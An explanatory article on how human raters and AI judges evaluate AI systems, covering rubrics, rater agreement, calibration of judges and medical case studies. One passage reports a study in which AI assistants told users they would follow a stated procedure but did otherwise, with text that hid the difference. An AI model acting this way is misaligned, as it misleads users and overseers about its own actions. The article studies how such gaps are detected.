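# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of AI systems and the testing of trustworthy-AI tools

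## What is tested, by whom, and what the terms mean

Human-in-the-loop evaluation tests an AI system with people taking part. They score its answers, try to make it misbehave, use it as they would at work, or make decisions with its help while someone records how well they do. AI developers, regulators, independent testers, and the hospitals, banks and offices that use AI rely on such testing because much of what they want to know about a system depends on the people around it. Many of them also use trustworthy-AI tools, which are software, checklists, procedures and courses for making an AI system fair, safe or transparent, or for checking that it is. People can also test whether these tools do what their makers intend.

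The natural unit for such a test is a use case, meaning one system serving one purpose for particular people in a particular setting. For example, Changi General Hospital in Singapore built an application that summarises the free-text reports of a colonoscopy and the accompanying tissue examination for the clinician. The summary contains eight key facts, such as the number of polyps and the size of the largest, and a recommendation for follow-up under American guidelines. The application uses a version of Claude, Anthropic's large language model. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital hoped to run the application at scale without a person checking every summary.

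A high score on a medical benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, would have shown the hospital that the underlying model could answer many medical questions. It would not have shown whether the application could interpret the abbreviations used by the hospital's doctors, or whether its follow-up advice was based on the right facts. To find that out, testers used about 100 old reports for which specialists had supplied the correct facts and recommendation. In some cases the application got a fact wrong but still gave the right recommendation, probably because several findings can lead to the same advice. A test that marks only final answers would count those cases as successes, even though the same misreading could lead to the wrong follow-up for a patient with different findings.

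*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, by the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives two general reasons for testing whole applications. The first is context, because a clinic can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. The second is complexity, because an application joins the model to data sources, processes and older software, each of which can fail. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework from the British government's testing community, calls testing the model "model-level evaluation" and testing the whole application "system-level testing".

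Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, analyzed a trial by Bean and others in which ordinary people consulted language models from 2024 about medical problems. Given complete case descriptions by doctors, the models alone named the right condition 95% of the time. The figure was 83% when they received a single message in patients' own wording, and 64% in a back-and-forth conversation. When the users had to name the condition with the model's help, they were right 34% of the time, no better than people without a model. A more realistic benchmark could have revealed the 31-point drop from 95% to 64%. The further 30-point drop to 34% arose from what people did with the answers, which testing a model alone cannot show. Raman and colleagues caution that the numbers may not carry over to other settings, and newer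 models may well give different ones, but the two sources of the gap would still need separate tests.

Most evaluations of medical AI do not use real patient records. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) cites a review of 519 studies, of which only 5% used data from actual patient care. Testing on real records does not by itself show how a model will perform in practice. *CardioBench* (2026), which tests seven models on heart-care tasks and draws on real cases from an academic hospital, concludes that its results do not support letting any of them work autonomously. It calls for later studies to measure how well clinicians and models perform together, how many errors someone catches, and what happens to patients.

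### Two meanings of "human in the loop"

In the more common of its two uses, "human in the loop" refers to a person who supervises a system in daily operation. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* defines it as human feedback or intervention that forms part of how the system runs. The European Union's expert group on AI defined it more strictly, as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" (quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The group thought this was often impossible and not always desirable, so it included looser alternatives, such as "human-on-the-loop", in which a person helps design the system and then monitors it.

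The other use refers to a person who takes part in a test. *Human In The Loop*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers both uses, since it includes people in the training, evaluation or active operation of a model. Both uses also appear in the Changi case. The testers proposed sending summaries with low confidence scores to "the human in the loop", meaning the clinician on duty. They also wanted a specialist in the loop during and after development to interpret unusual cases.

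"Human in the loop" can mean that people test a system or that a person supervises it in use, and confusing the two can do real damage. A company may test a fully automatic system with hundreds of people, while a bank may have a clerk supervise a system that nobody has tested with a clerk present. The bank can truthfully say "We have a human in the loop", but a customer learns very little from that. When a system has a supervisor, that person is part of what is being tested. This kind of supervision is usual, and AI Verify Foundation counted a human in the loop in 12 of the 17 applications in its pilot. If clinicians tend to accept whatever the screen shows them (automation bias), a safety argument that depends on their vigilance fails, even if the model is right most of the time. "Human-in-the-loop evaluation" uses the testing sense, and "overseer" is a clearer word for the person who supervises.

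### Who takes part, and what each can observe

A rater scores or labels a system's outputs against written criteria. For example, a rater could check whether one of the Changi summaries is readable and contains all eight facts. An organiser can give the same output to several raters to measure how far they agree, and with enough raters can cover thousands of outputs. Increasingly, an AI judge, which is a language model instructed to score another system's outputs, does part of this work, and people check a sample of its judgements.

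An ordinary rater cannot judge whether the follow-up advice is medically sound. That takes a subject expert, someone with professional knowledge of the field. Experts can also say what a good answer would look like, but developers often ask them too late. National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025) records a June 2024 workshop at which Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that developers often leave domain experts out when they decide what to measure, which leads to misleading evaluations. Experts are also busy, and the Changi testers struggled to get fresh labels each time they made a small improvement.

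Red teamers deliberately try to make a system fail or break its rules. In an afternoon, they can find a dangerous answer that might not come up in ordinary use for years. But they can't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use, because they look for trouble and most users do not. Field testers use the system for their ordinary purposes in realistic conditions while someone observes. They show how often things go wrong and how, such as when someone asks a vague question, skips an instruction or reads only half of an answer, but they will mostly miss rare disasters. Good data of this kind is scarce, and at the same workshop Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University said that the lack of genuine conversations between users and chatbots held evaluators back.

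An overseer makes or approves decisions with the system's output in view and can overrule that output. A tester can learn whether overseers catch errors or accept them only by watching them work on cases where some of the outputs are wrong. A field test may not show this if the system makes no errors during the test.

The remaining two roles are broader. An interdisciplinary assessor works in a team that examines one use case as a whole and might include a clinician, an engineer, a lawyer and an ethicist. The team can notice conflicts between aims that each specialist would miss alone, such as when a feature makes the system's reasoning easier to follow but exposes patients' data. An outside auditor comes from an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system, and can examine the developer's own testing as well as the product. This matters because *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack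 and Bendechache, 2024) found that the evaluation of trustworthy AI depends mainly on self-assessment. However, auditors see only what the company lets them see. Narayanan wanted new arrangements to give outside researchers access to user logs.

### What "trustworthy" means

Two lists dominate definitions of trustworthy AI. In April 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which it said should be lawful, ethical and robust (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics, which only partly match the European requirements.

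| EU expert group, 2019 | What it asks | Nearest NIST characteristic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and keep control | No separate entry |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, secure and reproducible, with a fallback plan | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | The operator protects personal data and controls data quality and access | Privacy-enhanced |
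| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know they are dealing with an AI | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to disabled people | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people, including future generations, and is sustainable | No separate entry |
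| Accountability | Someone answers for outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can seek redress | Accountable and transparent |

NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the basis for the other characteristics, so a system that does not do its job is not trustworthy, even if it protects privacy and is well documented. The lists of characteristics also partly reflect political choices. NIST is now revising its framework, and according to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

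Nobody can read accountability off a meter. Testers have to infer most of these properties from things they can observe, and the same observations may fit quite different underlying facts. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the difficulty a mathematical form. Let *o* stand for everything on record and *z* for a hidden property. A theory of how the two relate is a conditional distribution *q*(*z* | *o*), and it yields a joint distribution:

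*p*<sub>q</sub>(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

Summing over all values of *z* gives back *p*(*o*), whatever *q* is. All these theories therefore fit the records equally well, and collecting more records of the same kind cannot show which is correct. Mukundan and colleagues use epidemics as an example. With invented numbers, 100 recorded cases could mean 200 infections of which doctors detected half, or 1,000 of which they detected a tenth. Telling these apart requires a justified assumption or a new kind of measurement, such as testing a random sample of the population. Mukundan and colleagues discuss claims that AI systems generate about people, but the argument applies equally to claims that people make about AI systems. A system may receive no complaints because it is fair, or because the people it treats unfairly do not know that they could complain.

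Agreed metrics are scarce as well. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed the literature under the seven EU headings and found established metrics for fairness but little more than starting points for the other six. Even for fairness, a person must first decide what counts as fair in the particular use case. NIST likewise leaves the choice of metrics and pass marks to human judgment.

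The danger is that people measure what is easy. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools for race, ethnicity and sex. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the 2024 workshop that when advocates asked why the audits left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research told the workshop that some researchers had concluded there was no universal notion of trustworthiness and had turned to more specific properties. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind thought that people were still evaluating much the same thing but now called it "safety". Narrow claims about one use case seem a more workable target, though someone still has to argue that together they justify the trust.

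### Validity, reliability, usability and effectiveness

Validity is the extent to which evidence supports the claim drawn from it. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish it from accuracy with the example of an employer who uses a model to predict how long staff will stay, and rejects an applicant with a low forecast as lacking diligence. The forecast may be accurate and still fail to measure diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions (a failure of construct validity). The link between a candidate's schooling and later success may reflect prior advantage (internal validity). A pattern among past employees may not hold for the kinds of applicants the firm did not previously hire (external validity).

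The reliability of a system is its ability to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. If two specialists read the same colonoscopy report and record different numbers of polyps, their labels are unreliable, and so is a score that depends on them. Agreement would not prove the specialists right, because both might follow the same mistaken convention.

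Usability is how easily people can use a tool. It matters because even a sound check gives no protection if tired clinicians skip it. The automatic check that the testers built for Changi's summaries did not fit into the hospital's existing software, so everyday use would have required either substantial integration work or extra prompts from each user.

Effectiveness is the extent to which using a tool causes its intended result. Raman and colleagues describe a study by Abaluck and others in which health workers viewed notes written with a language model's help more favourably, and reconsidered their diagnoses and test orders in light of its advice. But the workers became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them, so their approval was a poor guide to the tool's effectiveness.

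### Tools, and the questions to put to them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) sorts the trustworthy-AI tools in its public catalogue into three kinds (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*). Technical tools are software libraries, algorithms and platforms for building or testing systems. One example is IBM's AI Fairness 360, which computes measures of bias. Procedural tools organise what people do, through checklists, risk assessments, template policies and documentation standards. Educational tools are courses, guides and training programmes.

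A tool can be popular and pleasant to use without being effective. The EU expert group turned its seven requirements into a self-assessment checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, and tested a draft in 2019 through a survey, interviews and an open call for feedback. Those are good ways to learn whether people can follow a checklist, but learning whether it leads to better systems would require comparing systems whose makers used it with systems whose makers did not. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST acknowledged the same gap in its own work and left it to future activities to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

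Changi General Hospital worried about whether its summaries were accurate and faithful to the guidelines. It also questioned whether the off-the-shelf score it had been using to check them reflected its own experts' judgment. These three concerns apply to any AI system: whether it works for the people who use it, whether it meets the stated requirements, and whether the instruments for checking these things work.

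## How panels of people rate AI outputs

The testers at Changi General Hospital could check an automatic score only against labels from specialists. Many evaluations rely on human labels like these. To produce them, evaluators sample outputs, write the rating criteria (a rubric), recruit and train raters, hide which system produced each output, measure how far the raters agree, and decide how to handle disagreements. A mistake at any of these steps affects the final score.

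### Sampling, rubrics and raters

The choice of outputs determines what a score can measure. For one part of the study, *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) put each of the 50 newest questions from a medical forum on Reddit to two chatbots, so the results describe ordinary questions on that forum. *HealthBench Professional*, an OpenAI benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT, instead selected cases partly because OpenAI's best models found them difficult. That leaves later models room to improve, but the failure rate on such cases is weak evidence of how often a clinician will encounter a failure at work.

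A rubric breaks the question "is this a good answer?" into smaller questions that different people can answer the same way. In the original HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, each medical conversation comes with criteria from physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion states one expectation and carries positive or negative points, and the rater marks it as met or not met. One criterion might award points for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and another might deduct points for recommending a harmful dose.

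Cornelisse and colleagues began with HealthBench's broad headings and a sliding scale from −10 to +10. Over three rounds, 23 experts split the headings into ten narrower domains, such as accuracy, safety and recognising uncertainty, each with a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They removed the neutral midpoint so that raters had to agree or disagree, and added a "not applicable" option. Raters start at the bottom of the scale and move up only if the answer has no flaw that rules out the higher rating, so one dangerous sentence can keep the rating low even if the rest of the answer is good.

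Raters tend to agree more when the questions are narrow. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two patient actors went through the same ten scenarios with doctors and AI systems. Rankings based on case-specific criteria were fairly consistent between the actors, but several broader ratings, such as how clearly the doctor or system explained things, had poor reliability. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* reports that yes/no criteria produced higher agreement than rating scales and took less than half the time. High agreement does not show that the criteria are valid, however. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no reason for weighting one point above another and does not formally link its criteria and weights to the medical evidence.

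Rating panels are often small and made up of similar people. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies and found that panels generally had five or fewer members, most often clinicians from a single specialty. In some studies clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic an answer was, although they are better at judging whether an answer is medically correct than whether a patient or parent will understand it.

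Some of the reviewed studies attributed differences in how raters interpreted the same criteria to poor training. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six Kenyan family physicians went through the rubric together and discussed unclear ratings before the main scoring began. Thirteen of the 15 raters in the OMNI study found such preparation helpful. They needed it because the rubric requires them to imagine an expert's answer before scoring the real one, and only three felt "very confident" doing that.

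### Scores or preferences

Raters can give each output an absolute score or say which of two outputs they prefer. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and Mehdiyev, 2026), five experts gave absolute scores to a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. They gave it 67.2 out of 100 for usability, close to the benchmark of 68, but only 48.8% for trust, well below the suggested threshold of 60%. A test that only asked whether they preferred this chatbot to another would not have shown that their trust in it was low.

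People use rating scales differently, which is a problem for absolute scores. In the OMNI study, pairs of raters gave the same rating only 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two "agree" ratings and the two "disagree" ratings, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%, because many raters had held the same opinion with different strength.

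Pairwise preferences avoid the problem of some raters scoring more harshly than others, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can still put two answers in the same order. But the number of comparisons grows quickly (ten systems make 45 pairs). Analysts often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *s* and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>). The resulting ranking is only relative, so the strongest system may still be unsafe. Preferences suit a developer choosing between two versions, but a hospital deciding whether to use either needs absolute scores.

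### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 outputs.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 outputs, so raw agreement is 0.90. But both pass nearly everything, and would often agree even if they handed out their passes at random. Both would then pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

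κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The kappa here is a modest 0.44 because the two raters often disagreed about which outputs failed. At least one rater failed 15 of the outputs, but both failed only five of those. If a failed output is one that could hurt a patient, the raw agreement of 90% is falsely reassuring.

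Kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails. If the two raters had agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails and disagreed on ten outputs, raw agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. Comparing kappas from sets with very different failure rates can therefore mislead. Cornelisse and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to such imbalance and, with the weights they chose, counts near misses as partial agreement. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across their scenarios. HealthBench and *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, use macro-F1, which measures agreement separately for each label and averages the results. In the earlier example, where most outputs passed, it is 0.94 for passes and 0.50 for fails, which averages to 0.72.

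Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each output and averages those shares over all outputs. It estimates chance agreement from how often the panel as a whole used each label. Different people may rate different outputs, as long as each output gets the same number of ratings, which makes the measure practical for large panels.

Each of these figures needs a margin of error. For the 100 outputs above, a common approximation gives kappa a standard error of √(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) / 0.18 ≈ 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77. A large number of ratings can also give a false sense of precision. The OMNI study collected 9,600 ratings, but they came from 15 people and covered 250 answers. Its significance tests pooled the ratings, which counted several raters' opinions of the same answer as independent evidence. Cornelisse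 and colleagues treat their comparisons between models as hypotheses for later work, which seems right.

### How far professionals agree

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which puts kappa a little under 0.4. That is low for yes/no questions that physicians had written for other physicians.

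Disagreement among doctors who rate AI answers is less surprising given how often doctors disagree in the rest of medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, and only 48% on borderline cases. In field trials of psychiatric diagnosis, kappa for major depression was 0.28. Doctors who disagree about an AI system's answer may simply be disagreeing about medicine. An AI judge that matched every physician's labels 95% of the time would agree with physicians more than they agree with one another.

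*ClinConsensus* compared two separate groups of physicians who graded answers to the same 250 cases and found substantial but uneven agreement. The answers that were difficult to grade were often plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or how to follow up.

None of these figures applies to crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online and usually pay by the task. Their agreement depends heavily on the task, the instructions and the screening. Borgohain and Mariathas mention a 2023 study by Zheng and others, which drew partly on crowdsourced votes about chatbots and found roughly 80% agreement between people. If each of two answers wins about half the time, chance agreement is about 50%, so 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. On a pass/fail task in which nearly everything passes, 80% agreement would give a much lower kappa because chance agreement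 would be higher.

### Disagreement as error or as information

Most evaluations combine several raters' opinions into one, though whether it makes sense to settle a disagreement depends on what caused it. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, 41 physicians and pharmacists rated the answers of a reference tool for clinicians. The organisers settled disagreements by taking the most common score and by using a modified Delphi method, in which experts reconsider their views over successive rounds. In *HealthBench Professional*, some opinions are combined before grading, since three or more physicians revise each case's rubric over three phases.

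Some disagreement is error, as when a rater misreads a sentence, gets tired or grades more harshly than everyone else. Harsh grading matters little in HealthBench, where the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels and the criterion for 15.8%, which left 81.8% unexplained. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They interpret the unexplained part as noise in how particular physicians respond to particular cases, but it must also include real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, because their model has no term for the case itself.

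The most useful finding is that physician raters disagreed more often when information was missing or unclear. Other physicians had tagged each conversation by the kind of uncertainty in it. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing context or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. So a team that sees its raters disagree should first check whether the test case states the patient's age, history and medicines. This won't remove most disagreement, since the tags explained only about 3% of its variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how many disagreements came from one-off mistakes. In a pathology study that did repeat cases, pathologists matched their own earlier readings of borderline biopsies only 53% of the time.

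Other disagreement reflects real differences between people. A cardiologist and a parent may rate the same discharge summary differently because they need different things from it, and neither has made a mistake. HealthBench provides little evidence about this, since all its raters are physicians and 94% of cases had exactly two raters. An organiser can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by having the same people rate some outputs again, supplying the missing facts, and checking whether a gap between groups recurs on new outputs. The gap should recur if the groups have different needs or values, but it won't recur in a pattern if it came from slips.

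Averaging raters' scores reduces error because independent errors tend to cancel out. If each rater's error has variance σ², the error of the average of *n* raters has variance σ²/*n*, so four raters halve the typical error. An average also gives a single score to whoever has to decide whether to use the system. When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a dose is correct, a dissenting rater may be wrong.

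Averaging does not remove errors that raters share, and it can hide the ratings of a whole group. If 80 raters give an application five points and the 20 patients who read it in their second language give it one, the average is a high 4.2, even though the application fails those patients. Borgohain and Mariathas add that a single "correct" label makes it impossible to tell whether a model was wrong or agreed with the minority of physicians. They cite work by Chen and others showing that, when experts can reproduce the reference labels only 70% of the time, an AI system's measured agreement with them could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

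There is a stronger case for averaging ratings within groups, on questions that have a correct answer, and for publishing the individual ratings so that others can check the result. Studies of helpfulness, tone or acceptable risk should report results separately for each group, which requires more people than most studies recruit. A panel of five specialists from one department, for example, can't show whether specialists and patients rate outputs differently.

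### Fluent answers and invisible actions

Raters may also all make the same mistake, such as scoring an answer higher because it reads well or sounds confident. This is hard to rule out for the Reddit questions in the OMNI study, where raters also scored replies by forum members whom Reddit had tagged as physicians. At least 45% of the ratings of these replies were negative in nine of the ten domains, while more than 90% of the ratings of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were positive in nine of the ten. The raters did not know which model had written an answer, but a quick forum reply is easy to tell from a polished chatbot essay. Gemini may have been more accurate, or its polish may have raised its accuracy scores. The study can't separate these explanations, and Cornelisse and colleagues do not treat the replies as a benchmark of doctors' performance.

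Raters may be biased. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) cites research by Cheng and others, who found that elaborate written reasoning makes invented facts harder for people to spot, and by Sharma and others, who found that people prefer agreeable answers to truthful ones. Rating clarity, accuracy and the handling of uncertainty separately helps, especially if raters check the facts before they judge the style. Answer length can sway automated grading, so *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the 525 cases of *HealthBench Professional*, reports length-adjusted scores. To test human raters directly, evaluators could show them the same wrong answer in hesitant and in confident wording and compare the scores.

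Even careful raters can't judge actions they can't see. Shin studied AI assistants, mostly models from 2024 and 2025, that users had told to follow a procedure, such as opening 50 files one at a time. An assistant might promise to do so and then process all 50 with a single command. The tool-call log, a software record of each action, shows whether it opened them one at a time, but the written answer may read the same either way.

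Ten volunteers without expert training saw only the text of 29 matched session pairs and sorted them into genuine, partial and false compliance. Shin excluded one volunteer from the main result because they knew about the tool use. Agreement among the other nine was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa was 0.130, or 0.074 with all ten). The assistant had followed the procedure in 15 of the items, but the majority vote recognised none of them.

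This is a small experiment by a single author, and guessing could plausibly have produced the zero. If nine people guess at random among three labels, five or more of them will pick the right one only about one time in seven, so the panel would miss all 15 about one time in ten. Shin acknowledges that experts who know how such assistants work might do better. The experiment does show that these volunteers could tell little from these texts.

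Shin argues further that no reader could ever do the job, human or AI, and bases this on a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *B* be what the assistant did, *Y* its text and *f*(*Y*) a rater's verdict. Then

*I*(*B*; *f*(*Y*)) ≤ *I*(*B*; *Y*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A rater can't extract more about the assistant's actions than the text contains. But the inequality leaves open how much that is. Shin's stronger conclusion concerns only the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict, and needs the extra assumption that this part is statistically independent of the text. Six AI judges given the same items were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, against about 33% for guessing, so the texts probably did contain some clues.

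Despite these objections, raters still need the tool-call log if a rubric includes a criterion about how a system did its work. More readings of the same record do not help, as in Mukundan and colleagues' epidemic example, but scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate.

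## How human raters and AI judges are combined

A panel of five specialists cannot read 10,000 patient summaries and the logs of what an AI assistant did while writing them. An AI judge can score them all quickly, but people need to check some of the scores to know how far to trust the rest. Evaluators combine human raters and AI judges in four main ways. People can label a sample and use it to correct the judge's scores. The judge can settle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to people. An AI assistant can criticise an output before a person rates it. Experts can write the scoring rules and leave the AI to apply them.

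### Correcting a judge with a labelled sample

To calibrate an AI judge, an analyst has it score a large set of outputs according to written instructions. People label a random sample of those outputs without seeing the judge's scores. The analyst then uses the differences between the labels and the scores to correct the judge's average for the whole set and to calculate a margin of error. The method fails when the sample is unlike the rest of the set, for example because people labelled only the outputs that the judge had flagged.

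*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, had 18 bilingual annotators label 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total. Agreement between their labels and those of the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, averaged a kappa of 0.64. Kappa shows how noisy a judge is but not whether it is too lenient or too strict, so it does not show how to correct the judge's average score.

Prediction-powered inference does. Angelopoulos and others introduced the method in 2023, and *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) applies it to AI judges. In its simplest form, the estimate is

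judge's mean score on all outputs + mean of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge passes 90% of 10,000 outputs, and people label 400 of them.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 320 | 40 | 360 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 328 | 72 | 400 |

The judge passed 40 outputs that people failed and failed 8 that people passed. The average difference is (8 − 40) / 400 = −8 points, so the corrected pass rate is 90% − 8% = 82%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in the correction with the much smaller uncertainty in the judge's average:

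√(0.1136 / 400 + 0.09 / 10,000) ≈ 0.017

Here 0.1136 is the variance of the human-minus-judge differences and 0.09 is the variance of the judge's scores. The 95% interval is therefore about ±3.4 points. The 400 human labels alone would also give 82%, with an interval of about ±3.8 points. The judge's 10,000 scores add about as much precision as 100 more human labels would.

The gain is small because the analyst still has to estimate the average difference between the judge and people from the human labels. The judge disagreed with people on 48 of the 400 outputs, so the difference varies almost as much across outputs as the human labels do (variance 0.148). Scoring a million more outputs would hardly help, since that shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. Correcting the judge still matters a great deal, because without the human labels an analyst would have reported an incorrect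 figure of 90% with a narrow interval of ±0.6 points.

The gain is large when the judge rarely disagrees with people and there are many more outputs than labels. If the judge had passed 83% of the outputs and disagreed with people on only 8 of the 400 labelled outputs (wrongly passing six and wrongly failing two), the estimate would still be 82%, but the interval would shrink to ±1.6 points. Without a judge, an interval that narrow would take about 2,300 human labels.

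Published gains are closer to the modest case. On one set of tasks in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*, earlier versions of the method narrowed the interval to 91–93% of its usual width and the new version narrowed it to 85%, compared with 89% in the worked example.

The simple formula can even produce a wider interval than human votes alone. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers in 68.34% of cases, and people preferred the chatbot under study about 76% of the time. If the judge was wrong as often in that chatbot's comparisons as it was overall, the differences between its votes and the human votes would vary more than the human votes themselves, and the interval would widen. PPI++, a 2024 refinement, avoids this by giving less weight to a less informative judge. In the worked example, the best weight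 is about two-thirds, which narrows the interval from ±3.4 to ±3.2 points.

### When a judge may replace a rater

Some evaluators want to replace human raters with an AI judge for a task. The judge's accuracy score is not enough to decide whether they should, because human raters disagree with each other and nobody knows what score a good rater would get. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed comparing the judge with each human rater in turn. Their test needs at least three raters, and 50 to 100 items are often enough.

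Suppose three doctors label 100 summaries. The analyst sets Dr A aside and checks, for each summary, whether the judge or Dr A agrees better with the other two doctors. Say the judge does better on 10 summaries, Dr A does better on 16, and they tie on 74. Counting ties for both, the judge is at least as good as Dr A on 84% of summaries, and Dr A is at least as good as the judge on 90%. The judge wins against Dr A if

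ρ<sub>judge</sub> > ρ<sub>doctor</sub> − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The two ρ values are the 84% and the 90%, and ε is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. With 0.2, the judge needs to beat 0.70 and does so easily. The analyst repeats this for the other two doctors, corrects for having run several tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of the doctors.

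The result depends heavily on the size of the allowance. At 0.1, the same judge would have to beat 0.80, and 100 summaries are too few to establish that 0.84 is really higher. The allowance is also largest for experts, whose judgement evaluators may be least willing to lose. Calderon and colleagues justify this by the cost of hiring experts, but a hospital checking for dangerous advice might reasonably choose a much smaller allowance.

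They also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible judge on their measure always predicts the majority label. A judge can therefore do well by predicting the majority label even where the minority is right. In their experiments with models from 2024, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets, but results differed within a single task. With photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tried passed on colour features and struggled with shape features.

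*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which crowdsourced datasets rarely meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, swaps one for the judge's label, and compares agreement before and after the swap. By default, a judge passes if the test rules out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

The study covered 18 models, including recent ones, and 20 datasets. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raised the figure to 47.3%, but this also gave each judge several chances to pass by luck. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17. On some datasets, no judge passed with the default prompt. Human raters had agreed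 very closely on one of these, Loneliness, so the task was not too vague to rate consistently.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test against them. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. Omar and colleagues warn against using the test where people barely agree beyond chance, because even a judge that answers at random may pass.

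### Sending uncertain cases to people

Routing decides for each output whether an AI judge or a human rater labels it, whereas replacing raters is a single decision for a whole task. The judge reports its confidence in each label. If that confidence is above a set threshold, the label stands, and otherwise people supply one. The evaluator ends up with a single set of labels from both sources. The risk is that the judge may be confident and wrong, since nobody checks the labels it is confident about.

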